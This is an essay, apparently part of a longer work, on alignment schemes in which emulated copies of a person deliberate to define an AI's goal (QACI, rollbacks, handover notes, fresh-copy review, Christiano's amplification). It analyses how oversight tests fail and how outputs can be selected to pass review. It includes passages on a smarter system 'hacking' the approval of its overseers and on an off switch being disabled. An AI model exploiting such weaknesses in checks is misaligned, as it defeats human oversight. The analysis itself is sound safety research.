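QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is the extreme case of a scheduled reset, because every step of the deliberation starts from the same moment in one real person's life.

In one version, a program on the volunteer's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and she has a fixed interval, perhaps a day, to produce an answer of up to the same size. Her actual answer doesn't matter. The same data almost certainly don't occur anywhere else by chance, so a definition can use them to identify her computer on that day. The AI's goal refers to what she would have answered if the question had been a message instead, such as a request for a utility function.

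She could hardly write a good utility function in a day. But she may answer with a formula, and the formula may refer to the answer she would have given to some other message. Let A(q) be her answer to the message q, and V(q) the value of that answer, read as mathematics:

V(q) = eval(A(q)), where A(q) may contain V(q′) for any message q′.

Suppose she receives the first message, q₀, makes a little progress, writes it up as a new message q₁, and answers "V(q₁)". The definition now asks what she would have answered on that same day if she had received q₁. That version of her might answer "V(q₂)", and so on until one of them writes down an actual utility function U:

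V(q₀) = V(q₁) = V(q₂) = … = U.

Version k starts from (s₀, q_k), like a copy who wakes up with a handover note. No one has to enforce the reset, because the definition refers only to that one day.

Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, worked this out in full mathematical detail. Leaving out the technicalities, their definition has five steps:

1. Take all the hypotheses about how the universe might work. For each one, search for the random block, giving more weight to simple and fast ways of finding it. The search yields a function γ, where γ(q′) is the world with the message q′ in place of the block.
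2. Follow the future of the world γ(q′).
3. Look in that future for a string of the form hash(π, q′) followed by π, where π is the answer. The hash is a signature computed from both the answer and the message, so an answer to a different message won't match.
4. Read π as mathematics. The formula has access to γ and the rest of the context, so it can reconstruct the whole procedure and call it again with a new message.
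5. Combine the results across all the hypotheses, either by averaging them or by a bargaining rule.

In this version the final result is a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions from 0 to 1, rather than a utility function over states of the world. The search may find several answers to one message, with different weights, and the last step merges the resulting functions into one.

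QACI has an advantage over the other designs because its deliberator is an ordinary person having an ordinary day, which is the condition we understand best. She hasn't been isolated, and she could have friends or colleagues in the room.

But something could still go wrong during the day. She might be hit by a truck while out walking, or spill coffee on her keyboard and submit nonsense. Someone else in that counterfactual world might even build a dangerous AI that hijacks her answer. Each of these is very unlikely on any given day, but the chain may be extremely long. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a chain of a million steps would have a 63% chance of at least one failure, and every later step depends on what the failed one passed on.

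Each version could call a thousand others with slightly different messages and ignore answers that are missing or garbled. This should protect against accidents such as spilled coffee, if varying the messages is enough to make the accidents independent. It helps much less against a persuasive bad idea, which might convince all of them.

QACI also does not require anyone to keep the resets. Any version of the simulated person can answer with a program for some other process, such as an emulation that reflects for ten thousand years without interruption. She also decides whether the chain continues, unless a stopping rule limits its length. This flexibility is useful if the original design proves too restrictive, but it could also let one overconfident version remove the main safeguard on all later versions.

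### Rolling back after an alarm

A schedule resets healthy deliberators as often as sick ones. A more selective design lets the deliberator carry on for as long as she is well, saves checkpoints c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on along the way, and restores one of them only if a test of her condition raises an alarm. The rule for the next state becomes:

s_{t+1} = c_j if alarm(s_t) = 1, and F(s_t) otherwise.

The checkpoints have to be stored where the deliberator can't access them, because she might overwrite the good ones if she became deranged. Choosing which checkpoint to restore is harder. The latest one preserves the most work, but it may already be affected, since insanity or value drift usually starts some time before anyone could detect it.

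Suppose that half of all problems trigger the alarm within six months of starting, half of the remainder within the next six months, and so on. A checkpoint from one month before the alarm then has only an 11% chance of predating the problem. Going back a year raises this to 75%. Going back five years raises it to 99.9% but discards five years' work, and only s₀ is certain to predate any problem.

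Because the simulation is deterministic, if it restores c_j and applies F again, the deliberator will have exactly the same thoughts, develop the same delusion and set off the same alarm. The process will repeat forever and never produce an output, so a rollback has to change at least one input. The definition can't use true randomness, but it can use a fixed source of random-looking numbers, such as the digits of pi. After the first rollback it might use the first hundred digits to rearrange the books in her library, and after the second rollback the next hundred. Telling her what went wrong would also change the input, but then she might learn to avoid the alarm instead of the delusion.

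If an emulated person goes insane or her values drift, restarting her from a saved state with her books in a different order helps if the problem arose from what she happened to read first. If it comes from her character or a fault in the emulation, it will recur in almost every run.

The same trick offers a better way to choose the checkpoint. The simulation can restart from each checkpoint a thousand times, with the books in a different order each time, and count how many runs set off the alarm. Suppose 5% of the runs from year 100 set it off, 6% from year 110, and 80% from year 120. Then something probably went wrong between years 110 and 120, and year 110 is a reasonable place to restart. Because the process is hypothetical, nobody has to carry out these runs, but the AI still has to predict their results.

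This works for problems that have a clear starting point. Slow value drift might raise the count from 5% to 80% over two thousand years without a sudden jump, so the designers would have to choose an arbitrary cut-off in advance.

Rollbacks can also prevent changes that ought to happen. Karnofsky imagines a government of digital people whose software resets the entire community to an earlier state if certain things change, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. He finds this disturbing because it could keep a dictator in power for an extremely long time, though he notes that it could also protect human rights. Similarly, if an alarm triggered a rollback whenever the deliberator abandoned some favoured belief, she could think for a million years and only conclusions that keep the belief would reach the terminal.

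### Rerunning until a test is passed

Rolling back after every failed test is much less safe than it sounds. The process repeats until a run passes, and although only a deliberator who passes can set the AI's goal, a run can pass either because it is sound or because the test misses its faults.

Suppose 10% of runs are sound and always pass the test. The other 90% are unsound, but a tenth of them pass. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 sound ones and 90 unsound ones pass, so only 100 of the 190 accepted runs, or about 53%, are sound.

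An accepted run has a 53% chance of being sound, compared with 10% for a run chosen without the test. Running the process more times makes it more likely that some run gets accepted, but doesn't raise the 53%. In this example, it takes about five attempts on average to get an accepted run.

The result depends on how common sound runs are, as well as on how good the test is. If a fraction p of runs are sound and always pass, and a fraction f of unsound runs pass by mistake, the proportion of accepted runs that are sound is

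p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Sound runs | Accepted runs that are sound, if 10% of unsound runs pass | Accepted runs that are sound, if 1% of unsound runs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The bottom row is the worrying case for very long deliberations. If hardly anyone stays sane and well-meaning for ten thousand years, most of the runs that pass the test will be unsound, even if the test catches 99% of unsound runs. The process will still end with a deliberator who passed the test and doesn't look unusual.

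Repeating the test makes little difference if it misses the same faults every time. A deliberator with an obvious delusion fails in the first year and gets rolled back, but one who has stopped caring about other people and can still give all the right answers passes every year. As the simulation repeats this process, a growing share of the survivors' remaining faults will be ones the test can't detect. Shulman's proposal for training emulations has a similar weakness. He suggests trying different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Any faults the performance tests missed would pass to all later generations.

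A second test of a different kind would help. If it also let through a tenth of the unsound runs, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, the proportion of sound runs among those that passed in the original example would rise from 53% to 92%. If both tests let through the same unsound runs, it would stay at 53%. It would also be sensible to have one test that never triggers a reset, and to abandon the whole process if a deliberator failed it. A failure would then count as a warning about the method, and the simulation couldn't keep retrying until a deliberator passed.

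If sound runs always pass, a long series of rejections means that sound runs must be rare. For example, if even 1% of runs were sound, there would be less than a 1% chance of 500 rejections in a row. So the definition should count failed attempts and stop after a fixed number, rather than accept a run that happens to pass on attempt 501.

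## What passes from one copy to the next

A reset returns the deliberator to the checkpoint, but it leaves her predecessor's handover note as it was. If copy 40 wrote something foolish, copy 41 reads it with a clear head and may well see through it. If she doesn't, she builds on it. Only the note differs from one copy to the next, so the whole deliberation reduces to

n_{k+1} = g(n_k),

where g(n) is the note that the volunteer would leave if she woke at the checkpoint, read n and worked until the next reset. Lasting drift has to travel through n. This helps the designers, because it is much easier to write rules for what a page may contain than for what a mind may contain.

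### How much a copy can read

Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words in an hour. If one-hour copies each add 500 words to the notes, the second copy needs two minutes to read them and the thirtieth needs 58. Copy 31 spends her entire hour reading. Even if writing takes no time, the copies do only 15.5 hours of thinking between them, and extending the chain doesn't increase that total.

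Longer intervals raise this limit but don't remove it. Copies who each run for a month and write at the same rate also run out of time after 30 resets, having together done about fifteen and a half months of thinking.

A copy could search the notes instead of reading them all, but then she has to know what to look for, and she will rarely look for an objection she has never heard of. Otherwise, the copies have to summarize. A month-long copy who sets aside eight hours for catching up can read 120,000 words. After a thousand years, a summary of that length has to cover the work of 12,000 copies, at an average of ten words each.

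Copies can cause drift through what they choose to keep, even if each copy is sane and honest. Suppose a note contains a striking argument and a dull qualification to it. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of cutting the argument and a 1% chance of cutting the qualification. After 500 handovers, the argument has a 61% chance of remaining and the qualification less than 1%.

Resets make this bias more consistent, because every copy has the same tastes. On the earlier scale, where 1 means repellent, a month of random nudges moves a copy about 0.003. If a tenth of that gets into the notes permanently, a thousand years of monthly copies produces a total drift of only about 0.03 when the nudges are random, but more than 3 when every copy leans the same way.

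In the forum discussion of hourly resets, one participant suggested editing the copy's memory instead, to keep the useful parts and remove the rest, which would save her the reading. However, a definition can easily limit the number of words on a page, while nobody knows how to write a rule that preserves her memory of an argument but removes its effect on her.

### An argument that the chain stays sound

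People debating Christiano's later work on AI looked for a positive reason to trust this kind of process, because it isn't very reassuring to list faults until one runs out of ideas. In the version they discussed, a simulated person receives a question, spends an hour splitting it into smaller questions, and hands those to other copies. A chain of handover notes is the simplest case, in which each copy sends one message to one successor. A supporter of the approach sketched an argument by induction:

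1. Start with the messages that could reach the system from the rest of the world.
2. Find a reason to think that these messages are very unlikely to cause significant value drift in a copy within an hour. Call such messages non-corrupting.
3. Add every message that copies could eventually produce by working on these for an hour at a time.
4. Find a reason to think that a copy never purposely turns a non-corrupting message into a corrupting one.
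5. Find a defence against copies doing so by accident.
6. Conclude that every message in the system is non-corrupting, so the system never contains a copy whose values have drifted.

This is convincing for some subjects. A copy can do real thinking about a Go problem or a mathematical conjecture for an hour without its values changing. The supporter guessed that almost no ordinary page of text would corrupt someone in an hour either. Turning a harmless page into a dangerous one would take a lot of work, and only an already corrupted copy would want to do it. To deal with accidents, the system could run the copies with many different sources of random noise and let them vote.

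A critic objected that step 2 is safe only if nobody is trying to write a corrupting page. The supporter had already accepted that powerful AIs elsewhere in the world could write one, but the critic thought a model of the person and a relatively crude search would probably be enough to do it. The deliberator could run such a search on her own copies without meaning harm. She might ask for the clearest statement of an argument and measure clarity by how many of her copies it convinces. If one page in a billion is corrupting, a trillion drafts will include about a thousand corrupting ones, and her measure may favour them.

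The critic also pointed out that a copy can corrupt the chain in good faith. If the system is to match a person who thinks for days or years, the copies have to tell each other what they have worked out. One of them may have a mistaken philosophical epiphany and pass it on. Step 4 doesn't exclude this, since that copy sincerely believes she is helping. Different sources of noise can filter out an epiphany that happens by chance, but not one that this person is prone to, whether by temperament or because the simulation is such a strange place to think.

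The critic's remaining objection was that the argument covers only the first use of the system. The system's answers are not ordinary text, so the questions people ask after reading them aren't ordinary either. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to help write a corrupting page. To prevent this, the designers would have to stop all information flowing from earlier answers to later questions, or show that the system and the part of society that uses it are safe together. A deliberation that exists only in a definition avoids most of this problem because it runs once and has no outside users. But the deliberator could recreate the problem by setting up a system of copies on her computer and consulting it every morning.

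The supporter called all three objections reasonable, thought the one about repeated use was the most serious for the argument's structure, and later admitted to having no good response. The sketch was only meant to show what a positive argument for safety might look like. The critic conceded that an argument of this form might work if nobody had to compete with other AIs and everyone could tolerate great inefficiency, though a rigorous version would need a deep theory of philosophical method. The hypothetical deliberation nearly meets the condition about competition, because the copies aren't racing anyone and nobody has to pay for their time.

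In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a critique of his later work, Christiano remarked that a giant organization made of aligned agents (agents trying to do what we want) can be unaligned. He hoped to show by induction that alignment survives when many copies work together, but said the argument "isn't trivial".

The word "significant" in step 2 is another problem. A note that shifts its reader's values one ten-thousandth of the way to something repellent doesn't corrupt her significantly, but 10,000 such shifts in the same direction would take the chain all the way there. The induction works only if each copy's output is no worse at all than her input.

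### How small risks add up

Suppose the argument almost works, and each handover has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a lasting corruption. The chance that a chain is still sound after N handovers, with a risk p at each, is

(1 − p)^N.

For 10,000 handovers this is about 37%. The table shows what happens over a thousand years with different reset intervals.

| Reset interval | Handovers | Chance of a sound chain if p is 1 in 10,000 | Risk per handover needed for a 99% chance |
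|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One month | 12,000 | 30% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| One week | 52,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 5 million |
| One hour | 8.8 million | practically zero | 1 in 870 million |

The table somewhat overstates the risk of short intervals, because a copy who lives for an hour presumably has less chance of a mistaken epiphany than one who lives for a year. But if the risk per copy is proportional to the interval, the lower risk offsets the larger number of copies, and the chain is equally safe with any interval. Shorter intervals make the chain safer only if halving the interval more than halves the risk per copy. They may even make it less safe, because part of the risk comes from reading and rewriting the notes, which every copy has to do however briefly she lives.

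The calculation assumes that the risks at different handovers are independent. They probably aren't, since the same person reads similar notes every time. If all the danger came from one flaw that the volunteer either has or lacks, then nearly every chain would fail or nearly none would, regardless of the number of handovers.

The calculation also assumes that a corrupted chain never recovers, which may be too pessimistic. Each copy wakes with the volunteer's original values, and some of them might read a bad conclusion, find it appalling and delete it. If a corrupted chain has a chance r of recovering at each handover, then in the long run the proportion of time it spends in a sound state is

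r / (p + r).

With p at 1 in 10,000 and r at 1 in 1,000, this is 91%, so a small chance of recovery makes a large difference. But r depends on what the bad note contains. A copy can easily reject a bare statement that suffering doesn't matter, but she will find it harder if the note also contains the best arguments of fifty earlier copies, who all thought exactly as she does, and a warning that newcomers always find the claim shocking at first.

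### Shorter and stricter notes

The simplest remedy is to allow only short notes. QACI's limit of a gigabyte is no help here, since nobody could read that much in a day, but a much tighter limit would give some protection even against a clever search. If the definition permits only M different messages, and each has a probability ε of being corrupting, the chance that any of them is corrupting is at most

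M · ε.

With a billion permitted messages and ε at one in a trillion, this is 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, no search can succeed, however clever, because there is nothing to find. However, the guarantee covers only one message at a time, and a copy who reads a hundred in sequence is effectively reading one much longer message.

Choosing one of a billion possible messages lets a copy pass on only about as much as two words chosen freely from a dictionary of 32,000. That is too little to explain a new theory of animal minds, so the copies could only work on problems that break into tiny steps.

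A milder version would divide the reading into a fixed part and a changeable part. An hour-long copy might read 5,000 words that the volunteer wrote before the deliberation began, explaining what she cares about and why, and then up to 1,000 words of notes from earlier copies. No later copy could edit the fixed part. Each copy would have 36 minutes left to think and would be reminded of the starting point. But the chain would lose most of its memory, and every copy would reread the case for whatever the volunteer happened to believe on the first day.

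The definition could also restrict the format, accepting only mathematical statements that come with a proof and having the computer check each proof before passing the statement on. This would stop false theorems, but most of what the deliberator needs to say about ethics can't be proved. A looser format could require every note to list its claims, the evidence on each side and a level of confidence. This would help preserve those dull qualifications. But a copy could still write up a mistaken epiphany as a claim with supporting evidence, and the format would make it even harder for her to pass on what she had learned from experience.

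The way a copy words her requests matters too. In the discussion with his critics, Christiano gave the example of an AI making toast for its user. It should ask for a fast way to make toast along with its pros and cons, rather than for the fastest way, which may have terrible side effects. Similarly, a deliberator who asks a copy for the argument most likely to persuade her successor will get something dangerous. She would do better to ask for the evidence and for whatever would count against it. The definition could require this wording, but it would be hard to stop her from wording the first request like the second.

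### Comparing separate chains

Several chains could work on the same question without seeing each other's notes, each with its library in a different order. The definition could then keep whatever most of them concluded. (Voting among individual copies works similarly.) But the timing of the vote matters a great deal. If three chains each run for 10,000 handovers at the risk assumed above, each has a 37% chance of being sound at the end, and the chance that at least two of them are sound is only 31%. A majority vote at that point would be worse than trusting a single chain.

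If three chains compare notes every 100 handovers, and all three then continue from a note that the majority accepts, the chance of staying sound throughout 10,000 handovers rises to about 97%. Each chain has about a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between comparisons, so two of the three rarely become corrupted in the same interval.

This takes three times as much thought, which hardly matters in a hypothetical process. It also relies on the chains making independent errors, which is a bigger problem. If half of the risk comes from weaknesses that the volunteer brings to every chain, the 97% falls to about 60%, and adding more chains barely helps.

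The chains' outputs also have to be comparable. Two sound chains will never write the same 15,000 words, so either they answer in a fixed format or someone has to judge whether their notes agree. Sound chains may also disagree, for example because they met the trolley cases in a different order. A majority vote might then settle a real moral question based on how many chains happened to start with Push.

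### Security amplification

Christiano's security amplification addresses the problem by giving each copy much less to read. It starts with a person whom the right message could corrupt, and tries to combine many copies of her into a system for which such a message is far harder to find. The idea comes from his later work on people supervising and training AI systems, but it also fits handover notes.

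The system stores a long document as a tree of short messages. A copy at the top might ask whether the document contains a good argument that fish feel pain. Other copies each examine one branch, ask smaller questions about the branches below, and send short answers back up. Nobody reads the whole document, and each copy sees only a sentence or two, so manipulation that works by building up sympathy and then exploiting it over twenty pages can't succeed.

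Dividing the work this way loses some of what the person knows. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* compares this to translation. A translator's skill depends on habits that she can't put into words and can use only when she sees a whole sentence in context. If the system splits the sentence among copies, that skill is lost, however many copies there are. In a passage the critique quotes, Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep breaking tasks down, which leaves the system with an impoverished overseer, "only able to respond to the billion most common queries".

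The critique argues that this would make the system less competent. The system would also become too literal, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. And it would lose much of its corrigibility, which the critique uses to mean roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Being helpful in this sense takes judgement about what someone wants and how to balance their wishes against their values, and people can't fully explain how they make those judgements.

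The same objection is even stronger for a deliberator whose entire job is moral judgement. A plan for a future society might make everyone comfortable but ensure that nobody can leave and nobody remembers wanting to. The volunteer would probably be horrified if she read the whole plan, but ten thousand copies who each approved one clause might never notice the problem.

As a remedy, Christiano suggested that the system learn the missing skills from outside sources, including human experts, while taking care over which sources to trust. He acknowledged that this requires trading off benefits against risks, and claimed only that it might isolate the problem from the rest of the training. According to the critique, this leads to the same dilemma. If the system consults an expert in large chunks, it may corrupt her and then learn from her, but if it consults her in small chunks, it won't learn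 everything it needs. The hypothetical deliberator has no outside experts anyway, unless the designers add some to the simulation.

A commenter on the critique argued that a system whose copies see a lot of information could be competent but might not stay safe, while one with highly restricted messages could be safe but incompetent, and that it is unclear whether any setting in between is good enough at both. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes a broader complaint about the family of schemes that includes security amplification. It argues that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but that his answers seemed to make other difficulties worse, and it identifies no single concrete design in which all the answers hold at once.

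A deliberation can at least use different settings at different stages. Thousands of copies could work on small pieces, and one copy could then read a long account of the results and decide whether the proposed utility function makes sense as a whole. She would face a risk that the earlier copies avoided, but the process would take that risk once instead of 12,000 times. The risk might still be well above 1 in 10,000, because selection and rewriting would have made the account nothing like an ordinary page of text.

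## Review by fresh copies

A deliberator who has worked for two hundred years may reach a conclusion that would have astonished her on the first day. One way to check it is to ask the person she was then. A fresh copy starts from the checkpoint s₀, reads the older copy's conclusion C and her argument E for it, and gives one of three verdicts:

R(s₀, C, E) = accept, reject or return.

If she accepts C, it can go to the terminal. If she returns it, the older copy reads her objections and tries again. The definition also has to specify what happens if she rejects it, for example that the last accepted conclusion stands.

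A copy who has to continue the work from a handover note has a reason to trust the note. The reviewer is freer to be suspicious of it because she doesn't have to continue the work.

Review works best against insanity. If the older copy thinks the flicker of the terminal is a message to her, a fresh copy who interviews her will probably notice within minutes, without needing to understand her philosophy. Value drift is harder to spot because the older copy is lucid and will argue fluently for her strange conclusion, whether it comes from better understanding or from drifted values.

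### A single reviewer

In the simplest version, one fresh copy decides. Showing her the utility function probably wouldn't help much, since it may run to thousands of pages of mathematics. If she reads the older copy's argument for it, she can check the reasoning, but the older copy gets a chance to persuade her. The computer could instead describe some of the futures that the function ranks highest. She would need less philosophical skill to judge these, but she can look at only a few, and a terrible future may sound very appealing in a short description.

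A reviewer can accept unsound conclusions and reject sound ones. Suppose half of all conclusions are sound, and she accepts 10% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. She seems strict, but half of the conclusions she accepts are unsound, the same share as without review. A reviewer who rejects almost everything is useful only if she rejects unsound conclusions more often than sound ones.

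Returning a conclusion for revision clears up misunderstandings, but it also gives the older copy practice at getting it past review. If a bad conclusion has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, it has a 64% chance of getting through within twenty. This can happen even if the older copy doesn't intend to deceive, because she rewrites whatever the reviewer objected to and keeps whatever worked.

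She could also use her computer to start fresh copies privately and try out drafts on them. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano guesses how many messages it would take to find one that makes a careful, well-briefed person stop cooperating. He feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random messages contain none, but fairly unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. He suspects that even slight selection would find such messages ten to a thousand times more often than random sampling. A deliberator with an unlimited computer could easily try more than 10³⁰ drafts, so the definition should at least limit how often she can start fresh copies.

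### Incomprehension and persuasion

Suppose the older copy has found a way to compare futures that contain infinitely many people, but the method requires giving up a principle that the volunteer considers obvious. A reviewer who doesn't know the mathematics sees only that her older self has abandoned the principle, so she rejects a real insight.

The older copy could instead lead the reviewer through the argument in thirty steps. But if the older copy missed a subtle error in step 17, the reviewer will probably miss it too, because she thinks the same way. Her acceptance then shows only that the argument convinces this particular person, which was already clear because it had convinced the older copy.

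In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed a similar problem for humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person's present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible rather than merely outrageous.

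A reviewer with an hour to spare can judge conclusions at a short distance. To judge those at a medium distance, she needs teaching, which exposes her to persuasion. She can't judge those at a long distance. Yudkowsky didn't rule out using wishes that nobody today could understand to decide the future, but he wanted people to be able to understand the reason for doing so. A reviewer might follow the same rule and accept a conclusion she can't understand if the older copy's method has done well on questions she can check. This is reasonable but risky, since a method that works for questions about fish can fail for questions about infinity.

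Years later, Yudkowsky saw both sides of the problem in Christiano's scheme for combining many short-lived copies. In a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he imagines copies who know only arithmetic and live for one day, just long enough to learn algebra. Together they are supposed to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them can tell whether the system is using the method for good or evil, so their good intentions can't influence the result. He would also expect a much smarter system trained to win the copies' approval to "hack" them.

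Christiano agreed that the second danger was real and said his scheme works only if the group can become more capable without that kind of optimization. He also expects even people with little time to converge eventually on good enough answers. That might happen if a great many copies build on each other's work, but it doesn't help a single reviewer who has to decide today.

How much a reviewer is taught affects both kinds of mistake. The following figures are invented and assume that half of all conclusions are sound.

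| Time spent studying the argument | Sound conclusions accepted | Unsound conclusions accepted | Accepted conclusions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5% | 2% | 71% |
| One month | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Ten years | 95% | 80% | 54% |

After ten years of studying the older copy's arguments, the reviewer has more or less become the older copy. A month of study is best in this example, but the right amount presumably varies between arguments, and the designers have to set it before they have seen any of the arguments.

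Another copy would help the reviewer by acting as a hostile expert. It could spend as long looking for mistakes in the argument as the author spent developing it, and the reviewer could hear from both. This works if recognizing an error is easier than finding one, as it often is in mathematics.

Christiano has suggested another test for arguments that are more convincing than they should be. Someone looks at how a person was persuaded and asks whether it ought to have persuaded her. Here, a second reviewer could read an account of how the first one changed her mind, without reading the argument itself. A third could then examine the second one's reasoning, and so on. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible case where a plainly wrong argument would pass every time. He thought that passing every time would suggest the argument was convincing for good reasons, meaning that the person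 would endorse being persuaded in that way. This is less reassuring when all the reviewers are the same person, because if she has too much faith in elegant theories, she will approve of being persuaded by one in every round of review.

### A veto without the power to propose

A reviewer who can ask for changes until she likes the result will end up writing it herself. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this. He wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," and considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome the AI had predicted and return a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop.

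Repeated vetoes can still steer the outcome. If the programmers try three designs and stop at the one they like, they have chosen among three outcomes and so have log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky thought three tries were acceptable, but said that if the first failed, the programmers should rethink their whole strategy before trying again. By the same measure, a reviewer who can reject a million conclusions has about 20 bits of influence. The process also needs a rule against aiming for conclusions that the judge will barely tolerate.

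A fresh copy with a veto would receive a conclusion, and perhaps a description of its consequences, and could only approve or reject it. If she were deranged, she couldn't write her delusion into the utility function. But she could still block a good conclusion or be persuaded to approve a bad one.

Yudkowsky himself asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thought something about a good future was guaranteed to horrify us too. A judge who stopped every future that horrified her would therefore stop the good ones as well.

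Yudkowsky suggested choosing a tolerant, broad-minded judge, but he didn't think that would make the job easy. One of his examples is a future that lets infants follow their own wishes instead of growing into ordinary humans. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads sophisticated philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky expected that he would get some such questions wrong, and he left open whether the process should have a judge.

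He also gave warnings more weight than requests. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A reviewer could likewise demand less explanation for a conclusion that protects something than for one that transforms the world. But she would have to check how much the conclusion rules out, because something that sounds like a warning, such as "Never allow any suffering", might rule out every future with people in it.

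*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues against relying on this kind of off switch. The switch might malfunction. If it kept stopping the launch, sensible people might decide it was faulty and disable it, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse. No one can remove a reviewer from a hypothetical deliberation after the AI's launch. But if the reviewers rejected everything, so the AI did nothing useful, the designers might well build a second AI without them.

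In the essay's most interesting case, the judge works as designed, but its designers have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. They try to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto. The resulting mind understands that it isn't based on a human, feels uncomfortable about interfering with a human project, and approves an AI that Steve would have hated.

A fresh copy could make a similar mistake for a simpler reason. She might feel that someone who has existed for an hour has no right to overrule two hundred years of work. Every copy would probably feel the same, so replacing her with another wouldn't help.

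### Panels and shared errors

A panel of fresh copies could vote, with the majority verdict deciding. As an illustration, suppose that there are five reviewers, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are wrong is

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's 20% is an error that all copies share. In 10% of cases, all five are wrong together. In the other 90%, each makes a separate mistake about 11% of the time, which brings her total back to 20%. If s is the chance of a shared error, q the chance of a separate mistake when there is no shared error, and M(q) the chance that most reviewers make one, the panel is wrong with probability

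s + (1 − s) · M(q).

For five reviewers this is about 11%, and no number of extra copies can take it below 10%.

| Reviewers | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 101 | less than 1 in a billion | 10% |

Even the right-hand column may be too optimistic. The simulation is deterministic, so five copies who start from s₀ and read the same text will have the same thoughts and cast the same votes. Such a panel is no better than one reviewer. Voting helps only if the definition makes the copies differ.

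The simulation could vary the fresh copies' mood, by waking some after a bad night and others after a pleasant morning. It could vary their information, by telling some that their older self wrote the argument and others that a stranger did, or by giving some the objections first. It could also vary the order in which they read the moral cases, since order affects even philosophers' judgments. These changes can turn a mistake that every copy would have made into one that only some make.

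Suppose that 6 of the 10 percentage points of shared error came from the volunteer's mood and the order of the documents, and that varying these made those mistakes independent. Five reviewers would then be wrong about 7% of the time, and a very large panel about 4%. The remaining 4% comes from what all the copies share however they wake up, such as the volunteer's education, temperament and blind spots, and any faults in the emulation. If she has never met a good argument against some assumption and wouldn't think of one herself, her copies will miss that argument whatever their mood.

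A split vote is itself informative. If cheerful copies accept a conclusion and tired ones reject it, the majority probably reflects how many cheerful copies the designers put on the panel. It would be better to send the conclusion back than to count the votes.

The definition could also require more than a majority. With five independent reviewers at the original error rate, requiring all five to accept would let through about 0.03% of unsound conclusions, but it would also block 67% of sound ones. If a shared tendency led all the copies to accept the same 10% of unsound conclusions, even a unanimity rule would let through at least that 10%.

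Adding a different person to the panel would reduce the shared error more than adding copies. A second volunteer would lack some of the first one's blind spots, though she would still share those of their time and culture. But giving her a vote would make the AI's goal depend on her values as well as the first volunteer's. Shulman suggests something similar for treaties between distrustful states, whose inspection teams would combine copies from each side's lineage. Any inspector could raise an alarm without the others' agreement, and messages would be short and public.

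### Reliability amplification

Christiano's reliability amplification is a more elaborate kind of panel, intended for failures that happen by chance. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine several copies of him into a group that does so on only one day in a billion. The basic procedure has three steps:

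1. Three copies discuss the problem, and each proposes an action.
2. Each copy votes for all the proposals she approves of.
3. The procedure chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each copy has a small chance ε of going bad, independently of the others. The chance that two or more go bad is about 3ε². The chance that exactly one does is about 3ε, and then everything depends on whether the two sound copies can recognize a good proposal. If h is the chance that the bad copy's proposal wins against two sound ones, the group fails with probability of roughly

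3hε + 3ε².

With ε at 1%, a group that chooses blindly (h = 1/3) fails about 1% of the time, which is no better than a single copy. If the bad proposal wins only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. Even a modest ability to recognize good proposals is therefore valuable, and groups made of groups could reduce the rate further.

Ordinary computers also guard against faults by repeating a calculation and taking a vote, but a calculation has a single correct answer, while questions about values may have many acceptable ones. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies who pick different good answers can't agree with each other, voting may not get the failure rate below 1%.

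In a long deliberation, the panel might choose one copy's plan, only for her to go mad halfway through it. The other two couldn't take over, because they never knew the plan. So Christiano wants the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. The deliberator's copies could write a joint handover note, though this would leave each copy less time to think.

The procedure also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. If one member of the group is a malicious superintelligence and the other two are ordinary humans, the superintelligence will probably win the argument. An older copy likewise has an advantage over two fresh ones, because it has two centuries of practice and remembers how they think. Reliability amplification therefore suits a group of equals, such as three fresh copies, better than it suits fresh copies reviewing an older one.

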